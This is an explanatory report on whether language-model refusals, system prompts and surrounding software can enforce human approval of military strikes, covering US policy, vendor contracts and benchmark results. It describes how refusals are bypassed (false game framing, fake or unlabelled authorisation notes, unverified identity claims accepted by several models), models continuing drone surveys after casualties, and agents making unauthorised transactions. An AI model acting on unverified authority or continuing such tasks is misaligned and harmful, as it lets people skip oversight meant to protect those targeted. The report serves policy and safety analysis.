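# Can model refusals enforce human approval in military uses of AI?

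## What human-approval rules require and which parts of an AI system could enforce them

A human-approval requirement allows an action only after an authorised person has approved it. Armed forces apply such rules to many uses of force. A system that follows one is commonly called "human in the loop", meaning that it cannot act until a person approves each action. The US military now uses language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, and some of the companies that build them say their own safeguards help keep a person in charge.

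A military headquarters might use planning software that gathers drone footage, intercepted messages and maps, and proposes a strike on a vehicle depot. One component, a language model, summarises the reports and drafts the order, and another sends the order to a missile unit. The headquarters' rules require an officer to approve the strike first. If no officer has, something has to stop the order. That could be the language model, which might refuse to draft it, the soldier at the launcher, who might ask who signed it, or something in between. How well each could enforce the rule depends first on what the rule requires, and the main US policy requires less than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests.

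### The standard in Directive 3000.09

That policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not make a human in the loop the standard, and its glossary does not define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) recounts a 2016 statement by the US mission to the United Nations that the vagueness is deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's operating environment, its function, the time available to engage and the ways the weapon might fail. Operators do not have to stay in constant control.

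The directive is more exact about who picks the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system is designed to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find and track potential targets, alert the operator to them, time the shot and guide itself to the target, as long as the operator decides what to engage. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that allow a person to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

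Only the semi-autonomous category, then, contains anything like a human-approval requirement, and it applies to the choice of target, while the machine determines the moment of firing. The requirement is also somewhat flexible. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive leaves open whether the operator's original selection still covers each tank that the swarm now hunts separately.

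Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on its intended use as well as its capabilities. Anduril, a US defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission by itself, and markets it as having an operator "on the loop", able to intervene. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage. The Altius could therefore work as an autonomous weapon, but its users reportedly operate it as a semi-autonomous one. The approval rule there depends on a mixture of system design and operating procedure, and people can change both.

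The directive also permits autonomous weapons, subject to two senior reviews. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must approve it again. Among other things, they verify that the weapon allows for appropriate human judgment. These Pentagon officials are approving a weapon, perhaps years before anyone fires it, and public debate often confuses this with approving a strike. Some department leaders also misread the reviews under the 2012 version of the directive, taking them for a de facto barrier to building autonomous systems at all, according to the national-security site Lawfare.

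Several kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, provided that they engage equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with the same limit;
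- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, again against equipment.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not lift the human-judgment requirement, which is in a separate paragraph and also covers weapons exempt from the reviews. The directive's closest equivalent to an automatic request for approval applies when a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. The weapon must then either break off the engagement or get further input from the operator.

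### Where decision-support software falls

The directive excludes several things, including unarmed platforms and mines. Its exclusions for cyberspace capabilities, however autonomous, and for systems "that are not weapon systems" matter more for language models. An AI model that chose a computer network to attack and then attacked it would fall outside the directive.

The last exclusion covers most of what a language model would do at the headquarters in the example. Software that recommends a strike without selecting and engaging the target is a decision-support system. If an officer accepts its recommendation and assigns a missile to the depot, the officer has selected the target in the directive's sense, and the missile remains semi-autonomous. The directive's requirements for testing, training and interfaces apply to the missile but not to the software that suggested the depot, and they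 set no minimum for how long the officer must look at the suggestion or how much of the underlying footage the officer must see. The law of war, the rules of engagement and the officer's own orders still apply, and an approval rule for such a strike would have to come from them.

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes cueing and prioritising targets, so the policy covers these functions when they are part of a weapon but not when they run on a planning server. If engineers connected the model to the missile so that the model's choice of target took effect without an operator selecting it, the combination would be an autonomous weapon system. Because it would modify an existing weapon, it would need both senior reviews unless an exemption or a waiver covered it.

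Critics disagree about how far to change the existing definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for treating the software kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system itself. Just Security says the definitions are broadly sound but unclear about AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation, and argues that the Pentagon should state where these agents belong. The case for the broader change seems stronger if the concern is human approval, since a person's choice at the weapon may mean little when software has already narrowed the options to one.

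### The human-approval sentence in OpenAI's contract

A company that sells a model to the military can write its own limits into the contract. *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which OpenAI published on 28 February 2026, sets out part of its contract for the use of its models on classified networks. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) At the time, the Pentagon was in a dispute with OpenAI's rival Anthropic over similar limits. The contract permits all lawful purposes but bars the department from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", though only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also bars the system from taking over other high-stakes decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same rules.

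In the contract, the word "independently" leaves room for a model to propose targets that a person then approves. More importantly, the prohibition applies only where law, regulation or policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09, the policy that most obviously applies, calls for appropriate human judgment but allows an autonomous weapon to select its own targets once senior officials have approved the weapon. The contract is therefore no stronger than the policy it cites. It is also narrower than the "red line" that OpenAI announces on the same page, which rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

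The sentence does add a remedy. If the department broke its own approval rules when using OpenAI's system, it would also breach the contract, which OpenAI says it could then terminate.

OpenAI says the department could not loosen the limits on its models by rewriting its policy, because the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today". The published language supports this only in part. The sentence on human control has no date, and the department could argue that it follows whatever policy is in force. The next sentence, which deals with testing, cites the directive with its date, 25 January 2023. Clauses that OpenAI did not publish may settle the point. Even on OpenAI's reading, the contract freezes the 2023 standard, which leaves "appropriate levels" undefined. OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards that it runs itself and on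 keeping its models in the cloud, and those do not depend on how anyone reads the sentence on human control.

### The order to revise the directive

Frozen policy became a practical question within months. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the secretary of war to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. Just Security described the update as still pending on 24 July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since, or how a new text would affect the human-judgment standard.

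The memorandum's wording leans towards command authority. One stated purpose of the update is to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and the phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which describes supervision rather than prior approval. The update must also fit a policy that no company should be able to prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend. A refusal that a vendor trains into its model, or a filter that a vendor operates, could conflict with that policy. Part of the answer may stay secret because the memorandum provides for a classified annex.

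### What Congress has proposed

Congress could put the standard into statute, where no secretary could rewrite it alone. The vehicle is the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defence policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. As Liang reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment", adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", and then spells out what systems would need:

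- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data to make it possible;
- a way to intervene or terminate;
- fail-safe mechanisms for manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes its language on lethal force, which essentially bans applying such force with AI or autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". That would make the standard binding, but it still wouldn't require a human in the loop. The listed features would let a person watch, stop and later reconstruct an engagement, but none would require a person to approve each strike. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

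The House version would require the Pentagon to update its directive after considering many of the same issues, but leaves more to the department's discretion. A separate U.S. Senate bill, S. 4697, would widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to one that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human involvement. Because of the "or", a weapon that only identified targets would count. Planning software would still be excluded unless it counted as part of a weapon system.

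None of this was law by the autumn. On 14 July a Senate vote to move towards debate on the committee's bill failed, 50 to 46, according to the roll call in LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate still had only the committee's text, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). A week later the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust limits in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

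Nuclear weapons are the exception to the looser standard. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a Biden administration policy document, promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. A framework that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25 in 2024 banned using AI to remove that human. NSPM-11 rescinds the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which on its face includes the framework but not the separate posture review. The Senate committee's draft would prohibit by statute the use of AI or autonomous technology for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang notes that this prohibition does not extend to the targeting of nuclear weapons, which a bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have covered.

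### The parts of an AI system

A person or a machine has to apply any human-approval rule. A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. The developer trains the model by adjusting the weights over an enormous number of examples until it produces the desired outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. In the strike example, the model receives reports, instructions and an officer's request as text, and it produces text such as a summary, a draft order or a command to another program.

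A refusal is an output that declines a request, in whole or in part. In refusal training, developers adjust a model's weights so that certain kinds of request tend to produce refusals. Because a refusal is only text, it stops a strike only if the software or person that receives it stops. Over-refusal, which means declining a legitimate request, is also an error that matters in military use. The directive's glossary defines a "failure" as any inability of a system to perform as intended, which is broad enough to include over-refusal. The glossary adds that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets.

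The system prompt is text that the deployer places before the user's input to set the model's role and rules. It might include an instruction not to draft strike orders without an officer's approval. The deployer can rewrite it in a minute without changing the model's weights. The model processes the prompt with the rest of its input, and training makes the model likely, but not certain, to follow the prompt when other text conflicts with it.

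Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. It changes the model's weights, so it can change any behaviour that earlier training produced, including refusals. A developer might fine-tune a commercial model on military documents and terminology to produce a mission model, a version adapted for national-security work.

A model cannot send anything to a missile unit by itself. It needs an agent scaffold, which is software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and acts on its outputs. The scaffold sends the model a task and reads the reply. If the reply contains a command such as a database search, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The scaffold is ordinary program code, and its developers decide which tools to include. If they include no tool for transmitting orders, the model cannot transmit them, whatever text it produces.

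A classifier is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and can flag or block them. A classifier monitoring the planning software might check for strike orders that mention no approval. It processes only the text it receives, so an order that falsely mentioned an approval could pass.

An approval rule could therefore take hold in any of these places:

- The model, if training has made it output a refusal when approval is missing. The developer controls this until someone else fine-tunes the weights.
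- The prompt, if the deployer writes the rule into it.
- The filter, meaning a classifier that blocks unapproved orders on their way in or out. Its operator may be the vendor or the military.
- The surrounding software, if the scaffold, or an approval gate outside the model, holds back every order until a valid human authorisation arrives.
- The weapon interface, if the launcher accepts only targets that an operator has selected there.
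- The chain of command, in which officers and crews refuse to act on an order that nobody with authority has approved.

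## What a model can know about whether a human has approved

A language model's output depends only on its weights and the data it receives, so an officer's approval of a strike can affect the output only if some trace of the approval reaches the model as input. This limits what a refusal can enforce, however well the developer trained the model.

### Identical inputs get identical treatment

Suppose the planning software asks the model on two different days to draft the order against the vehicle depot. On Monday an officer has approved the strike and on Tuesday nobody has, but the software sends the same words and attachments both times. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the two replies may differ, but the odds of each possible reply are the same on both days. If the model refuses this request one time in ten, it does so at that rate with or without approval. A more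 capable model would do no better, because the input contains nothing about approval.

A model with weights θ that receives input x produces output y with probability p(y | x, θ). Human approval can affect the output only by changing x, because it does not appear in the expression.

Real requests would rarely match so exactly. Approved ones might more often name an officer or cite an order number, and training could make the model sensitive to that. A standard result in probability limits how much this helps:

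P(refuse | not approved) − P(refuse | approved) ≤ D

D, the total variation distance, measures how much the inputs in approved cases differ from those in unapproved cases. It is 0 when both kinds of case produce the same mix of inputs and 1 when no input occurs in both. If D is 0.1, a model that refuses 1% of approved requests can refuse at most 11% of unapproved ones. Better training can bring a model closer to that limit, but only a change in the inputs can raise it.

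When approved and unapproved requests look alike, the developer must choose between refusing them all, which blocks strikes that an officer has approved, and complying with them all, which lets unapproved strikes through. The developer can avoid this choice with a rule that the model declines unless the input states that an authorised person has approved. A refusal cannot enforce anything stronger than this, and the rule is only as reliable as the statement. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) applies a similar test to AI safety methods in general, namely whether their sources of real-world context are hard for an adversary to manipulate.

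### One target list with two uses

The problem gets worse when approval should come after the model has done its work. Suppose a model receives satellite images and a request to rank the likely military targets in them, with coordinates. The request could come from a decision-support system, in which an analyst compares the list with other intelligence and strikes out a few entries, and an officer then decides what to attack. It could also come from a system in which a short program sends the top entry's coordinates to an armed drone, which flies there and attacks. Under Directive 3000.09, that combination would be an autonomous weapon system.

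The model receives the same input and produces the same ranked list in both systems. Even in the first system, nobody has approved anything when the model produces the list. A model that refused to produce it until someone had approved a strike would therefore be useless to the analyst. To treat the two systems differently, the model would need information about where its output goes next.

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military did not want to use AI to develop the second kind of system, "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", as quoted in Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). That statement may restrain the people who build the software, but it doesn't help the model determine whether a human has given approval.

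Existing refusals tend to apply at a different point. In *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, asked commercial models to mark and prioritise targets in real satellite images of Minab, Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex. The models usually complied across its drone and satellite tests. Vals AI did not ask them to make strike decisions, which it says they typically refuse to do. But someone building the second system doesn't need to ask a model for a strike decision, because a line of ordinary code can turn the model's ranking into one.

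Several kinds of extra input could help a model tell the two systems apart:

| Extra input | Who supplies it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence stating that an officer has approved, or will review the list | Whoever writes the request | Whether it is true |
| A system prompt describing the system and its users | The deployer | Whether the description still fits the system |
| A list of the tools the model can call | The scaffold's developers | What other software does with the output |
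| An entry from a log of approvals | The military's own software | Whether the entry belongs to this strike |
| A signed authorisation | The officer, through a secret key | Whether the officer judged well |

Nearly all of a model's evidence of approval comes from the people the rule is meant to constrain, or from software they run. Refusals based on it could still catch honest mistakes, such as an analyst's tool that someone has connected to a weapon without updating the approval procedure. They offer much less protection against a deployer who means to skip approval, because the deployer can write whatever description gets the model to produce the list. A signature is the hardest evidence to fake, but a language model is poor at checking signatures, so ordinary software would check it and pass the result to the model as text. That software could itself hold back the order.

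A model's output changes in response to statements it cannot check. When models refused in Vals AI's tests, telling them that they were playing a game almost always ended the refusal. This was false, but the models could not tell that from their input.

Labels can also get lost before a message reaches the model. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) adds to requests a note that a supervisor has authorised the action. In one version the note is labelled "UNVERIFIED", and in another it has no label. A program that summarises messages before forwarding them could easily drop the label. The model at the end of the chain would then receive a report of authorisation with no sign that it had been marked unverified.

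### Clicks, authority and judgment

A rule on human approval may require only that someone clicked a button, or it may also require that the person had the authority to approve. A stricter rule may require that the person also judged the strike with adequate information and time.

A click is the easiest kind of approval to detect because it leaves a record. If the record is in the input, the model can compare it with the request and flag an approval that names a different depot or dates from last week. The model cannot tell whether a person or a script clicked. Even a person's click may not cover the action that follows, because the person may have approved an AI agent's description that differs from the real action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) examines this problem.

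Authority to approve depends on such things as rank, delegated powers and whether a superior has since withdrawn them. Given a current roster and the rules of engagement, a model could point out that a captain has approved a strike that needs a colonel's approval. But it would also need to know who gave the approval, and conversation is a bad source for that.

In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) tested a claim about identity rather than approval. They told five models that the user had helped to develop them, and none accepted the claim at first. They then asked each model to write questions that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user. Claude refused, saying it had nothing to check the answers against. ChatGPT wrote questions but maintained that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote a test, graded the answers and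 accepted the user as a developer, although the answers drew on public information and the user had provided no credentials.

Three of the five models in this small study went from correctly doubting a claim to accepting it without real evidence. The mistake did not affect permissions, and Qwen and Mistral both replied that the user's new status unlocked nothing. Abbas and Xu conclude that authenticated identity has to come from a security component outside the model. An officer's name typed into a prompt is no better evidence than the claim they tested.

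In its guidance for Claude, Anthropic addresses one version of this problem by telling the model to "be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic" (quoted in Frazier, 2026, *Interpreting Claude's Constitution*). Suspicion is a sensible default when false claims are common and the model can do without the real ones. The trade-off is harder for a military model, because most messages presented as coming from headquarters would be genuine, and a model that treated them all as suspect would hinder operations.

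The demand for informed judgment is closest to the directive's own standard, and a model could detect the least about whether it was met. Timestamps would reveal some failures, such as an approval that arrives two seconds after a forty-page file, too soon for the officer to have read it. But a long pause is little evidence of reading, since the officer may have been doing something else. If the model wrote the summary the officer used, it could tell from its input what the summary left out, though not whether the officer looked elsewhere.

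*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) draws a related distinction for AI agents in general. Software can determine whether an action stays within set limits, such as a budget or a list of permitted files, but it can only estimate what the user intended. The paper criticises the habit of calling both results "verified". Speed adds to the difficulty. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that short decision windows turn nominal supervision into rubber-stamping.

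### The soldier who refuses

The best case for refusals starts with the duty of soldiers to refuse orders they believe to be unlawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) teaches this duty, and also teaches that a superior's order is no defence to a war crime. Armies depend on obedience, so the duty applies mainly to plainly illegal orders. But it means a commander who wants a crime committed has to find people willing to commit it.

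Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document published in January 2026 that describes the values and behaviour the company intends for the model, extends this idea to AI. It argues that abuses of power have always needed the cooperation of many people, and it counts Claude among those whose cooperation is needed. Its central comparison, quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026), is that just as "a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters", Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even when Anthropic makes the request.

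People who make this argument worry about what happens when AI takes over soldiers' work. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, cites South Korea in 2024, where various commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something worse. If software did those commanders' jobs, nobody would be left to refuse. Forethought therefore wants models for government use to have some firm limits, such as never assisting a coup, but concedes that it is hard to set them without making models refuse legitimate requests. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends writing such limits into both the documents that define a model's behaviour and the terms of government contracts.

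Shany's *In Claude We Trust?* (2026) argues that safeguards built into an AI system would protect human rights better than terms negotiated between a company and a government, partly because outsiders struggle to monitor what states do in national security. In a March 2026 talk at Yale Law School, Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution, described refusal as conscientious objection, or a kind of boycott. The model may withhold its work but may not resist in other ways, such as by interfering with its own training. Carlsmith noted that a boycott becomes more powerful as AI does more of the work, but he called constitutions only "one limited mechanism" against abuse.

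All of this makes a reasonable case for having the model itself refuse some requests. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system. A model can be trained to refuse an order to fire on peaceful protesters because the text of the order shows that it is wrong, but an unapproved order to strike a vehicle depot reads exactly like an approved one, so the model can't tell them apart by their text. The soldier's duty to refuse is strongest when the order itself shows that it is illegal, and a missing approval usually isn't visible in the order.

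Under the rule on superior orders that the ICRC teaches, a soldier who carries out an illegal order is guilty only if he or she knew of the circumstances that made it illegal, or could reasonably have been expected to know. Soldiers often have ways to find out. A soldier at a launcher might see that the command post is empty, remember that yesterday's order came with a signature, or call another unit. The model has only the information the scaffold forwards, and if the software splits a task across many calls, each call may contain only a fragment of it.

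Soldiers can also be court-martialed for what they do, which gives them a reason to check and gives commanders a reason to expect questions. No court can punish a model, and Shany warns that reliance on AI may let people deflect responsibility onto the technology. Copies of a model also share the same weights, so wording that gets one copy to comply will probably work on the rest, whereas soldiers have to be persuaded separately.

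In an interview quoted by Salon (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for keeping people involved because constitutional protections in the military depend on humans who would disobey illegal orders. He said that fully autonomous weapons may lack those protections. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) adds that without proper oversight, such weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the critical judgment that professional troops do. On that view, a model's refusal could at best partly replace a soldier's.

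Anthropic's constitution may not apply to the models the military uses. Abiri cites the company's statement to *TIME* that these "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution", and the document covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models. Nossel, in *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, criticises the company for offering one Claude with firm ethical limits and another that does almost anything the Pentagon asks.

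### Asking for confirmation and noticing that nobody is there

A defender of refusals can fairly reply that the comparison overstates how well soldiers can verify orders. A missile crew in a bunker sees a screen and a code, and it too can be deceived. The crew's advantage is mostly that it has a second way to check, such as a telephone line that the sender of the order does not control. Engineers could give a model a similar channel, and the quality of that channel would then matter more than whether a soldier or a model was using it.

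Before ranking the targets, a model could also output a question about who will review the list. In the analyst's system, a person would answer it, but in the automated system, the drone's software would receive the question instead of coordinates, and the attack would probably stall. The builder would discover this in the first test and could add a line to the system prompt stating that an officer reviews every output. The question would still have been useful, because somebody would have had to write down a false statement that an investigator could later find.

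A warning may suit the problem better than a refusal. Shany suggests the constitution should require the model to flag precautions, such as verifying a target in real time, before it recommends an attack. The model can attach that reminder to every ranking without information about who will read it. An analyst would need only a few seconds to read the reminder, and it might prevent a mistake, but the program that feeds the drone would discard it.

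The last reply is that inputs often contain signs that no human is present. Requests might arrive every two seconds through the night, ask only for machine-readable coordinates, and never mention a name. Such signs raise D, as defined earlier, so training could use them. But they are ambiguous because an analyst's dashboard may also send automatic requests and need machine-readable answers.

Models also have to act on the signs. In one of Vals AI's simulated drone surveys, models reported whether people were visible in an image. A strike followed each positive report, and the models then received pictures of the aftermath. Most continued after seeing casualties. One model wrote in its reasoning that the image looked like a scene with casualties, added "that's fine, just report", and then named the drone's next waypoint.

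## How refusal training and system prompts work, and how often they fail

Suppose the system prompt forbids the model to draft a strike order without an officer's approval, and the request for the depot order states that no officer has approved it. Suppose also that nobody has altered the model since it left the developer, and that it runs without agent software. Whether the model refuses then depends on its training.

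### How developers train refusals

After its first and longest round of training, a model only continues the text it receives. It learns to refuse requests in a later stage, called post-training, in which the developer trains it to act as an assistant.

The simplest method is to train on example answers. People or other models write replies to thousands of requests, some of them refusals. The developer then adjusts the model's weights θ to make each reply y to a request x more probable, which means reducing −log p(y | x, θ). A developer could teach an approval rule with pairs of examples. In one, the request mentions no approval and the reply is a refusal. In the other, the same request has an approval attached and the reply is the requested order. The choice of examples matters a great deal. If every refusal in the set involved missiles, the model might learn to refuse requests about missiles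 and still draft unapproved orders for artillery. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* that developers put heavy effort into choosing examples.

Developers also train the model on rankings of its own replies. The model writes several replies to one request, a person or another model ranks them, and training makes the higher-ranked ones more likely. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, crowd workers help improve the company's models by choosing between replies.

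The scoring determines how the model trades wrongful refusals against wrongful compliance. If the judge's penalties are c_refusal and c_compliance, the model earns the best average score by refusing whenever

P(violation | x) > c_refusal / (c_refusal + c_compliance)

If wrongful compliance is 99 times as bad as wrongful refusal, the model should refuse any request with more than a 1% chance of breaking the rules. A developer who wants fewer refusals can lower the penalty for wrongful compliance, but the model will then also comply with more requests that break the rules. Reducing both kinds of mistake requires a better estimate of which requests break the rules.

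Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can train them to apply a written policy in that reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using a large and varied set of examples to teach the model the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Training on a written policy suits an approval rule better than training on examples of refusals alone, because a policy can specify who may approve what, and for how long. But the model generates its reasoning the same way it generates its answers, and one wrong step can lead to a wrong answer.

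### Why the result is a probability

Post-training changes the probabilities of a model's replies rather than adding a rule such as "if no approval, refuse". A model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs the model picks one at random according to these probabilities. The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a reply starts with "I" with probability 0.9, and "cannot" then follows with probability 0.8, the probability of opening with "I cannot" is 0.72.

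*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) defines the probability of a refusal as a sum:

P_refuse(x) = Σ p(y | x, θ), taken over every reply y that counts as a refusal

Training can push this sum very close to 1 for requests in the training set and others like them, but not to exactly 1, because the formula that converts a model's internal scores into probabilities gives every token some chance. An operator can avoid the random draw by always taking the most likely token, so the same request nearly always gets the same reply. But a small change in wording can still make a different token the most likely, and no developer can test every wording that a headquarters will use.

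Small failure rates also add up. Suppose the model fails to refuse an unapproved request once in a thousand times, and 1,000 such requests arrive, each independent of the others. All the refusals hold with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

To bring that down to 1%, the failure rate would have to be about one in 100,000.

Real failures would probably occur in clusters, not independently. If staff send their requests through a standard form, wording that gets past the refusal once will probably do so again. The average would still be one failure per 1,000 requests, but the quiet periods between clusters would make the model seem more reliable than it is.

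### How models learn to rank the system prompt above the user

An approval rule would normally sit in the system prompt, and a person who wanted to skip it would write as the user. The model receives both messages as one long text, with markers showing where each begins and what kind of source it came from. Developers have to train the model to give one source priority. They build conversations in which the system prompt and the user disagree, and reward replies that follow the system prompt. OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that produces malicious instructions for the model to resist.

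OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the Model Spec gives every policy and instruction an authority level, and that when two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, lists the levels as root, system, developer and user. A military deployer would usually write at the developer level, above the soldier who types a request but below OpenAI's own rules. The ranking is therefore meant to stop the soldier from overriding an approval rule in the deployer's prompt, but the deployer can still rewrite that prompt.

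Some refusals don't depend on the deployer's wishes. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) tells the model to obey developers and users except in specific categories that require a refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that helps only as far as it safely can. Its examples of harm include advice that helps a user carry out a violent act. Read literally, this would cover approved military strikes as well as unapproved ones, so the exception can't serve as an approval rule.

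Models vary a lot in how well they learn the ranking. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a test of eight models on conflicts over formatting, word choice and style. Some tended to follow the system prompt and some the user, while for others it made no difference which of the two an instruction came from. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, usually followed the user. The researchers could tell from its internal activity which of the two it would follow. In a test of four conflicts, they raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0% by shifting that activity. Whether the same method would work for safety rules is an open question.

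*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) reports that models often ignore the priority of system prompts over user messages, yet strongly obey social cues such as authority or consensus. This weakness seems especially awkward for armed forces, because a user message that mentions what the general wants is such a cue.

### How often system prompts hold

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), the broadest recent test, ran 32 model configurations five times each through 499 scenarios in which a user's request conflicts with the system prompt. In a typical scenario, the system prompt bans a word and the user asks the model to say it. On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 followed it 98.3% of the time, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B 60.4%. Closed models averaged 88.7%, while models whose weights anyone can download averaged 78.6%.

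The models had the most trouble following restrictions on actions. They obeyed a system prompt's ban on all tool use only 53.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% for a ban on one particular tool. GPT 5.4, however, had a perfect score in this category. A ban on all action is closer to an approval rule than a ban on a word is, and a deployer shouldn't assume that a model that avoids a banned word will also obey a ban on action.

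The wording of the rules made a large difference to how often models followed them. McCauley and colleagues found that average compliance rose from 78.3% with plain rules to 93.2% when the rules also told the model to ignore attempts to override them. When the rules also prescribed the exact refusal, the average fell to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%. The models may not have broken the underlying rule more often, because a reply that kept the rule but used the wrong words also counted as a failure. Wrong wording would still matter if other software relied on the exact refusal.

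Newer models do better on their developers' own tests. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-ranked instructions. Those attempts came from GPT-Red, the same system OpenAI used in training, so the figure may somewhat overstate the model's resistance. Even at that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 9.5% chance of at least one success.

Another OpenAI test comes closer to testing an approval rule. OpenAI trains Astra to follow a confirmation policy, supplied as instructions, that requires the model to stop and get the user's approval before certain actions, such as making a purchase. OpenAI gave the models office tasks in simulated workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions that invited mistakes, and measured how often something went wrong with and without the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol is an earlier OpenAI model.

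| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The written policy helped the older model most, probably because training had already made Astra more careful. Astra was trained to follow the rule and had it in its instructions, but still produced an unauthorised transaction in 4.3% of these tests. OpenAI designed the tasks to be adversarial, so the everyday rate should be lower. That lower rate may not apply to a planning cell working under pressure, with overlapping permissions and vague orders.

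### How often models refuse, and refuse wrongly

Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, without the classifiers normally used with it. When the model had no system prompt, 5.33% of its replies helped with the harm in question. Adding the system prompt of Anthropic's public chat service, which includes safety instructions, cut this to 0.47%. A deployer who left out the prompt would lose that improvement. On a matching set of legitimate requests about sensitive subjects, the model refused none without the prompt and 0.34% with it.

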